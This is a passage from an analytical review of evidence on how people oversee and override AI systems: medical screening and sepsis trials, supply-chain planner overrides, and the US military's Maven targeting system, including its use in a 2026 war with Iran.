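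Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Trainees could not always rely on their own eyes. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper version of one set of clips, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person had a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera, who posed no threat, so correct labels had plenty of room to improve their decisions.

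### What military personnel say about trusting AI

Studies of more senior officers have mostly asked about trust instead of testing decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. Lushenko (2024) had earlier reported in *Trust but verify* that service members' trust in working with AI depended on its technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and whether regulators oversaw it.

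Such answers can help a military decide what to explain to its users, but they may not predict how people behave. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people who expressed more trust in AI changed their answers more often. In the West Point comparison, expressed trust did not predict who followed wrong advice. People may also fail to notice that advice has swayed them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral dilemmas, no participant who received a robot's advice described following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, but they might have given the same reasons even if the advice had changed their minds.

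For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries in January 2026. Average support for using AI to identify targets for air strikes was above the middle of the scale in every country. Of the six military uses in the survey, a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in all nine countries.

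## Trials and follow-up studies in working hospitals and clinics

Unlike the experiments, studies of real patients can measure whether doctors missed a cancer, began treatment sooner or saved a life. But researchers cannot deliberately introduce errors into real care, so these studies mostly show how well doctors and a system do together, and provide less evidence about what doctors do when the system is wrong.

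### Breast screening with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk to determine whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, on cancers that screening missed.

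| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are the trial's best evidence on errors of omission. If the software gave a tumour a low score and the only radiologist reading the scan overlooked it, it could later be diagnosed as an interval cancer.

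Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and interval cancers did not increase. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard, with a ratio of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases.

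Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives if they were going to grow, or led to needless treatment if they were not. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The number of women with false alarms was similar, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other, so the extra detections did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

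Other screening programmes that adopt AI may not find more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that detection with AI was about the same as with conventional double reading (ratio 1.01). MASAI was the only clear outlier among the studies that used AI for triage. The meta-analysis attributes this to how MASAI allocated risk to preserve sensitivity. The saving in radiologists' time is better established than the gain in detection.

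MASAI tested the software and the radiologists together, so it does not show how often a radiologist dismissed a correct mark. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from two British screening centres. The researchers knew which women had later developed cancer. An AI system replaced the second reader, and pairs of human readers arbitrated. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every proposed recall.

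After arbitration, the arrangement with AI was about as accurate as two human readers, but arbitration had removed much of the AI's contribution. The AI or the first human reader had recalled 32% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, and after arbitration 9% were still recalled. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, including 80 where the original screening had also missed the cancer.

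In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the tumour's position, the AI had failed to mark it correctly, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. Arbitration also spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer a recall that the AI or the first reader had proposed, but the arbitrators could not pick out the few early cancers among the false alarms. The AI halved the number of initial readings and increased the number of arbitrations by 53%, so more of the human effort went to contested cases.

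### Moving scans up the queue

The English LungIMPACT trial tested whether reordering a worklist speeds up care. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care at five NHS trusts. An AI system read every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the system also flagged suspected abnormalities in the worklist so that staff could report those X-rays immediately.

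| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. A saving of 13 hours makes little difference when patients then wait about two weeks for a CT scan. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI prioritisation in this setting. They suggest that an AI flag could instead trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, further tests.

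The AI's classification differed from the radiology report for 30% of the X-rays in the trial. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases and found nothing that needed action in 81%. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI classed as abnormal and the report classed as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both classed the X-ray as abnormal. However, the AI may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite mistakes by the people who wrote the reports.

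An alert can speed up treatment when a team is ready to act on it. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied four Houston-area hospitals that switched on a stroke tool one after another, in a mostly random order. The software checked scans for a blocked large artery and alerted the whole stroke team on their phones, where they could view the scan and message each other in the same app. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 11 minutes, from about 100 minutes.

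The trial cannot separate the effect of the detection software from that of the messaging. Because it included only patients who had a clot removed, it also could not show whether doctors overlooked blockages that the software missed, or whether other patients waited longer for their scans, as the simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues predict.

Faster reading can also mean less checking. At a Singapore hospital, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) studied software that ordered chest X-rays by urgency and drafted a report on each (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). Eight radiologists reported 1,054 X-rays in the usual way, then reported the same images with the software at least four weeks later. For X-rays the AI had classed as normal, the median time from opening the image to finishing the report fell from two minutes to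 12 seconds.

Twelve seconds may be enough for an experienced radiologist to confirm that a chest looks normal, and a ready-made report saves typing. But the study did not measure accuracy. Sridharan and colleagues take some reassurance from the radiologists' removing at least one suggested finding in 47% of cases. The radiologists added a finding that the AI had not flagged in only 3%. They could remove a suggestion after looking at one marked spot, but to add a finding they had to search the whole image. The 47% figure is evidence that they resisted errors of commission, but little evidence about errors of omission. The 3% figure could mean either that the AI missed very little or that the radiologists stopped searching.

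### A chatbot that briefs the specialist

Patients at many large Chinese hospitals go straight to a specialist without a referral. PreA is a chatbot that interviews them first and writes the kind of report a family doctor might have sent, covering the patient's history, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and recommended treatment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without using it. Results did not differ significantly between patients who used PreA alone and those who had help from staff.

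Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, and specialists spent about 15 seconds reading its report. The consultation then took 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes without PreA. Patients found communication easier, although they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated the report's help in coordinating care at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the usual report, which was easy to improve on because it contained only the patient's age and sex.

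Tao and colleagues also tested whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They took 876 clinical notes from the three groups and trained a classifier to tell whether a note came from a patient who had used PreA. The classifier should have beaten chance if the reports had changed what doctors wrote in some regular way, but it did not (P = 0.81). The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues call the classifier result "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

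The test makes it unlikely that specialists copied text wholesale, but the trial's design had already made copying difficult. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes. They could still accept the suggested diagnosis and write it in their own words.

Comparing groups of notes could also hide PreA's influence on individual diagnoses. Suppose PreA suggests acid reflux for a patient whose doctor would otherwise have diagnosed gastritis, and gastritis for another whose doctor would have diagnosed reflux. If both doctors follow the suggestion, both diagnoses change, but the notes still contain one case of each. A classifier that looks for a general difference between the two sets of notes would not detect these changes. The classifier was also tested on only about 290 notes, so it could have missed a modest difference.

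The trial also compared PreA's diagnoses with the doctors', but the result is harder to interpret. The two agreed in 67% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the doctor's note was blank, so they agreed in more than 90% of the cases that could be compared. Some of this agreement may be coincidence. The researchers could have estimated how much by having the comparison group talk to PreA too and withholding the reports, much as Cusacovich and colleagues did in Madrid.

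The specialists' answers suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. This influence may have helped patients, but the trial did not check whether the final diagnoses were correct. Participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial. If hospitals use the time saved to see more patients, doctors will not have more time to question the reports.

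### A second opinion in primary care

PreA shows its assessment before the doctor has formed one, whereas a tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reviews decisions the clinician has already entered. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. A green signal means no concern, and yellow marks advice the clinician may ignore. Red interrupts the visit with a warning the clinician has to look at, but the clinician still makes the decision.

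*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

The order of events matters for human control because the clinician commits to a judgement before the system can narrow the options. It also means that every warning leaves a record of whether the clinician changed course. Early in the rollout, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. They did so less after Penda coached them and tracked their responses, so the benefit came partly from management.

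However, the raters judged written records, and a prompt can improve a record without improving care. If the tool reminds a clinician to note how long a fever has lasted, the record is more complete even if the treatment stays the same. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better was slightly lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish whether care improved.

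### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, and many hospitals use software that checks patients' records for early signs of it. The Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the 2021 validation of 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

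Together with the model's specificity of 83%, these rates imply the following for every 1,000 hospital stays.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 |

Doctors who relied on the alerts would overlook the 44 patients for whom none came. Checking every alert would turn up about seven false ones for each true one. After enough false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue, and doctors may then ignore some of the 22 correct alerts. The validation shows why alert fatigue was likely but did not measure it, because it assessed only the model's predictions.

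A single doctor could not easily have discovered this failure, because a false alert shows only that one patient did not have sepsis, and a missed case produces no alert. Researchers found it only when they compared alerts with outcomes across thousands of patients.

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, which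 suggests that alert fatigue can be avoided. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, about three times the share of Epic's alerts that were correct, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The difference in deaths is weaker evidence. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, but the patients differed in how soon a clinician confirmed it. Clinicians may be slow to confirm an alert when the symptoms are confusing or the ward is overwhelmed, and either could itself raise the risk of death. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only as far as the records capture them.

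Later studies have also been encouraging. When two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a deep-learning model called COMPOSER, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to a before-and-after study by Boussina and colleagues (2024). A trial by Arabi and colleagues, published the same year, has a stronger design because it introduced electronic sepsis alerts in 45 Saudi hospital wards in random order. It found about 15% fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. A hospital's ability to respond to an alert may therefore matter as much as how sophisticated the model is.

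### Detection rates without AI

Reviewers can correct an AI system only if they keep their own skills. In colonoscopy, AI software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

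In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied how experienced doctors performed without AI after it had come into routine use. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
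| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The difference of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is probably not due to chance alone. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose practice predicts this kind of decline, but there was hardly any direct evidence of it in medicine before this study.

No centre went without AI over the same six months, so this before-and-after study cannot rule out that the decline would have happened anyway, for example because of the season or a change in staffing. The patients may also have differed. Every patient had a colonoscopy without AI before it was introduced, but afterwards some had one with it. If doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Statistical adjustment can account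 only for differences that the researchers recorded.

The study also covered only 19 doctors, who averaged about 42 colonoscopies without AI before the change and 34 after it. These numbers are too small to show whether most doctors got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when no boxes appear, and might recover within days of working without the software. A real loss of skill would take longer to reverse. Three months of data are not enough to tell which happened. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups without it several times.

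If doctors who are used to AI become worse at finding polyps without it, a trial that compares their work with the software on and off will exaggerate its benefit, because their unaided performance has already declined. The decline would matter most when the software is unavailable or misses a polyp, since the patient then depends on the doctor's own search.

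## Records of planners who override supply-chain systems

Companies that plan stock with software often have a record of how often planners overrule it and whether they were right to do so. The software logs each proposal, the planner's change to it and, days or weeks later, what customers bought. An analyst can then compare the planner's decision with what would have happened if the planner had accepted the proposal. The evidence comes from thousands of ordinary decisions, so nobody has to plant errors in the proposals to obtain it. Hospitals seldom keep such a record of doctors overruling an AI system.

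### How to score an override

Suppose a system proposes an order of 100 units, the planner orders 130, and customers want 105. Each unsold unit costs the company €1 in storage and markdowns, and each missed sale costs €4 in lost profit.

| | Units left over | Sales missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's proposal (100) | 0 | 5 | €20 |
| Planner's order (130) | 25 | 0 | €25 |

The planner was right that demand would exceed 100 but raised the order too far, so the override cost the company €5. If a missed sale had cost €6 instead, the proposal would have cost €30 and the override would have saved €5.

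A single outcome is also weak evidence of good or bad judgement, so researchers need many overrides to separate judgement from luck. The planner may have known that a street festival would raise demand to 130 in dry weather, and that there was an even chance of rain. At the original costs, the proposal would then have cost €70 on average and the override €12.50, so the override would have been sensible even though it rained.

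The log is also incomplete, because sales equal demand only while stock lasts. If the planner had accepted the proposal, the till would have recorded 100 sales but not the other five customers. If the planner had cut the order to 80 and sold all 80, the company could not tell whether the system's extra 20 would have sold. An analyst can therefore fully score an override only when some stock is left over, which makes increases easier to judge than cuts.

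### Forecasts that planners adjust

In many companies, people correct the forecast before anyone orders anything. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes them.

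| Company | Forecasts | Share that staff adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical manufacturer | 5,165 monthly | 63% |
| Food manufacturer | 2,360 monthly | 92% |
| Household products manufacturer | 2,803 monthly | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 weekly | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 weekly | 8% |

The software forecast demand from past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the figures, using information such as promotion plans and weather forecasts. They adjusted about 12,500 of the 60,000 forecasts, so the evidence on human judgement is much smaller than the full set.

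On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. This is probably because people make large changes when they know of a specific event, such as a promotion, and small ones when the number merely looks wrong to them. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept adjusting even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

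Reductions were much more likely than increases to improve accuracy, and increases more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a general bias towards optimism. Increases were also larger, averaging 57.5% of the system's forecast among the manufacturers, compared with 21.7% for reductions. A few extreme cases inflate both averages (the medians were 20% and 14%). Some adjustments may also reflect what a department hopes to sell. In an earlier study of a multinational, 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts.

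Part of the apparent advantage of reductions could come from how companies record outcomes. If a company counts sales rather than customers' orders, a forecast that is too low can look accurate, because the company stocks too little, sells out, and records sales close to the forecast.

### What store managers and merchants know

Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five shops of a supermarket chain. Store managers consistently changed the system's proposals by moving orders from busy days to quieter ones. The analysis suggests that they improved on the system by considering the work of handling deliveries in the shop and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the system ignored. An analyst who scored these overrides only by the system's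 measure of cost might have counted many of them as mistakes.

The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The managers' knowledge was valuable, but they had less reason to override the system once it could use that knowledge.

Planners who change the timing of an order may be well informed in one supply chain and acting out of bad habit in another. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers constantly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The paper discusses behavioural biases as a possible cause.

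*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car-parts retailer significantly reduced the profitability of the system's decisions on average. However, merchants did better than the system on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature or declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so the merchant's knowledge of the market probably adds more. A company that looked only at the average might abolish overrides and lose the benefit for newer products.

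Store managers also change staff schedules generated by software. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a vision statement that drew on 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, cites studies by Kwon and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 that link these changes with higher labour productivity. The managers knew what individual employees could do, information the software often lacked, especially for new hires. They also treated some of the system's constraints as flexible, and many final schedules had people working at times when the system listed them as unavailable.

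The managers may have asked these employees first. If they did not, some of the gain came from changes that burdened employees in a way that a productivity measure does not capture. The link between schedule changes and productivity is also only an association, because a good manager may both change more schedules and run a more productive store.

### Old habits at Zara

In 2008 the clothing chain Zara tested a system that recommended clearance prices, and revenue rose by almost 6%. When Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers ignored its recommendations so often that the company didn't get the full benefit. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

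Before the system arrived, managers had set prices largely by how long the stock would last, and they continued to do so although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would reject the recommended price, and each additional price the manager had to set with a 6.8% increase. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the system more when they had more prices to set. People with a heavy workload may fall back on a familiar rule of thumb instead of deferring to software.

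Zara later changed the screen twice. The first change, displaying the revenue measure that the system was maximising, had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. The second added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. With both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also report higher revenue, which is better evidence that the decisions improved than greater agreement alone, because managers could simply have been deferring to the system more.

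### Smaller orders after an empty shelf

A log records that a planner changed an order, but usually not why. Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers packing goods into boxes and proposed two kinds of override. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* defines them as information deviations, in which a person knows something that the algorithm does not, and complexity deviations, in which the person fails to understand its advice. Sun and colleagues interpreted a switch to a smaller box than the algorithm had chosen as an information deviation. A packer may see, for example, that a soft jacket will fold to fit.

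By this distinction, the car-parts merchants' changes to growing products were probably often informed, while many of the Zara managers' changes were not. Telling the two apart would be more useful before the outcome is known. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* looked for a warning sign in the records of an upmarket European supermarket chain. The data cover 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and chilled ready meals, with no promotions. When the system proposed an order, the person in charge responded as follows.

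| | No stockout in the past week | Stockout in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the proposal | 7,423 (79%) | 1,502 (76%) |
| Ordered less | 1,370 (15%) | 410 (21%) |
| Ordered more | 568 (6%) | 70 (4%) |

People ordered less after running out, not more as one would expect. The study attributes this partly to censorship bias, the habit of treating recorded sales as demand. If a shop sells its last ready meal at midday, having sold 60, software can estimate the afternoon's lost sales from the morning's pace and propose 110 for the next day, which looks excessive to a planner who sees sales of 60.

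The planners were also likely to cut a proposal that was large compared with their usual orders. A proposal's relative size predicted cuts better than a recent stockout did, but cuts made after a stockout did more to raise the risk of another one. A simulation with data from two other stores suggested that the chain could avoid some stockouts, at reasonable inventory cost, by blocking cuts after a recent stockout. The law rarely requires human oversight of stock orders, so a retailer could usually block these cuts.

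The main data cover two product groups in three stores, and one person ordered each group in each store, so the data reflect the habits of only about six people. The main analysis also counts an empty shelf as a failure, although a planner may accept that risk to avoid throwing food away. Blocking every cut after a stockout would also stop a planner who knew that a nearby office was about to close. A retailer could instead ask for a reason before accepting the cut, which would keep the benefit of the planner's knowledge and leave a better record.

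### Agents that decide when to alert a planner

In the systems above, a person sees a proposal and accepts or changes it. Newer systems run continuously and involve people less often. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms set the price of the vast majority of products, while managers monitor them and can override them. The monitoring agent in the warehouse example from Supply Chain Management Review involves people even less, contacting planners only about risks to a performance target.

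Planners who never see a routine forecast cannot make the small adjustments that often reduced accuracy in Fildes and colleagues' data. But they also cannot correct a problem that the agent overlooks, so the likely human error shifts from a bad override to an error of omission.

A target for a whole region can hide a shortage of one product. Suppose a region sells 200 products in equal amounts and has a service target of 95%. If 199 of them meet 97% of demand and one is out of stock, the regional average is 96.5%. That is above the target, so the agent raises no alert, even if the missing product is infant formula. A planner reading the whole list might have noticed the shortage. A separate target for every product would reveal it but would also produce more alerts.

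In the same design, users can set targets and planning parameters, or the system can update them from its monitoring data. Automatic updates could keep a plan realistic, but they could also lower a target until a shortage no longer counts as a risk. A company that allows automatic updates should log each change and have someone review it.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can act only on what the company observes and measures, and that much of what matters in a physical supply chain is not reliably recorded. They also warn that models "can degrade silently" as patterns change. A planner who reviews every product each month has some chance of noticing this decline, but one who sees only alerts may take fewer alerts as good news.

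Companies can measure some of these omissions. If 40 products ran out last month and the agent had warned about 30 of them, it missed a quarter. As with the sepsis alerts, finding this out requires comparing outcomes with alerts, because an override log does not record warnings the agent never gave. The count still leaves out problems that do not empty a shelf, such as slowly growing excess stock.

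### Authority on paper and in practice

Planners may also become less willing to disagree with the alerts they do receive. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting AI advice, even when the rejection was correct. This gives employees a reason to agree with the advice regardless of its quality. In *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, a commentary on the vision statement, Hosseini Dolatabad argues that authority can quietly shift to algorithms as a result, because following them feels safer than challenging them. Poor supplier choices, for example, might then receive less scrutiny.

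The override records do not yet show such a shift, though the argument is plausible. Zara's franchise managers initially followed fewer than half of the recommendations, and the supermarket planners changed about a fifth of the proposals. To detect a shift, a company would have to follow the same planners for years and check whether they overrode less even though the system's proposals had not improved, because a falling override rate alone could mean that planners had good reason to trust the system.

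In *Augmentation or overwhelm*, Shurrab and Jonsson (2026) found that planners had more formal authority at companies using or building generative AI, but that it was harder to define which decisions were theirs to make. They compared job specifications at four such companies (Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and The Warehouse Group) with those at similar companies that were doing neither, and interviewed four senior supply-chain managers. The finding is compatible with Hosseini Dolatabad's argument, since someone can gain authority on paper while becoming more reluctant to use it. But job specifications describe what employers want, and four interviews cannot establish how planners behave.

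Evidence that the newer systems perform better mostly differs in kind from the override studies. Supply Chain Management Review states that the agents it describes did weeks of work in hours, but the gains in service it reports are projections. Cohen and colleagues cite two case studies by the firm AD3 Analytics as showing better service and lower inventory costs at large companies. They also cite language-model tools that could cut the time to a decision from days or weeks to minutes. Faster decisions are not necessarily better, and none of these examples measures how well planners judge the advice or how many problems the software misses.

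The vision statement itself cites a 2023 comparison in which machine-learning forecasts did not consistently beat classical statistical ones. It also notes that a more accurate forecast may not change how much a shop orders. If a product comes in cases of 24, the shop needs three cases whether the forecast is 63.5 units or 65.3.

### A proposal for supplying ammunition

The draft ammunition order that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose is part of a wider plan to apply similar methods to military supply. They make clear that the system does not exist. Their starting point is that Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, so artillery units could now run out of ammunition sooner. They would extend Maven to cover four steps:

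1. Forecast how much ammunition units will need, using the planned targets that Maven already holds.
2. Collect each unit's stock, recent use and expected needs for up to 72 hours.
3. Draft the order for the commander.
4. Plan deliveries with the kind of scheduling software that parcel companies use, plus a live map of which roads are passable and safe.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect such a system to produce a delivery plan in minutes. Staff could use the time saved to react faster or examine more alternatives, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders might instead reduce the time and number of people available for difficult judgements.

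The main obstacle is that data about trucks, drivers and depots sits in individual units' files, and its owners are often reluctant to share it. As long as the system lacks this data, officers will have good reasons to override it, much as the store managers did. In one of the study's examples, from air operations, software finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots for a mission. Unless the database includes the pilots' qualifications, someone has to ask the squadron whether the pilots may use the weapon.

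Parcel companies also do not deliver under fire, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge, and the companies' methods for measuring demand may not transfer well. A battery that needs 140 shells but has only 100 will record 100 fired, just as a shop that runs out of stock records only what it sold. Supermarket software can estimate lost sales from how fast a product sold before the shelf emptied. But gunners who expect to run short may fire less from the start, so their earlier rate of fire would also understate what they needed. A system that forecasts needs from past use could then order too little and show no shortage.

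The Army could reduce this risk by recording the fire missions that units cancel or postpone for lack of ammunition. It could also save every draft order with the order the commander sends and compare both with what the units actually needed.

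## What is known of AI targeting systems in use

Armed forces publish no records of targeting comparable to a retailer's records of what its planners decided and what customers bought. None has published a trial that compares targeting with and without AI. The public relies on official statements, contractors' claims, anonymous testimony and outside analysis of casualty records. Officials and contractors know the systems well but have reasons to praise them. Anonymous officers can describe daily practice, but readers cannot judge how typical their experience was. Casualty researchers are independent but cannot tell which strikes involved AI.

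### Maven from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge of a team that would bring AI into military operations. The team's programme, Project Maven, began by using computer vision to search drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that put the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

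The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first test in August 2020 did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. The claim that 20 people could now do the work of 2,000 comes from these exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reported that a cell of about 20 had matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

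The comparison is between an exercise, Scarlet Dragon, and a war. Scarlet Dragon began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team was studying how the corps developed the software, so it interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one development exercise. The figure is reasonable evidence that Maven saves labour, but it does not show how often either cell chose a wrong target.

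Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If a single cell of 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, at one stage gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Human oversight proved useful in the exercises when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it.

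Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for it. These headquarters direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

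### Strike rate and review time in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 320 a day after the first day.

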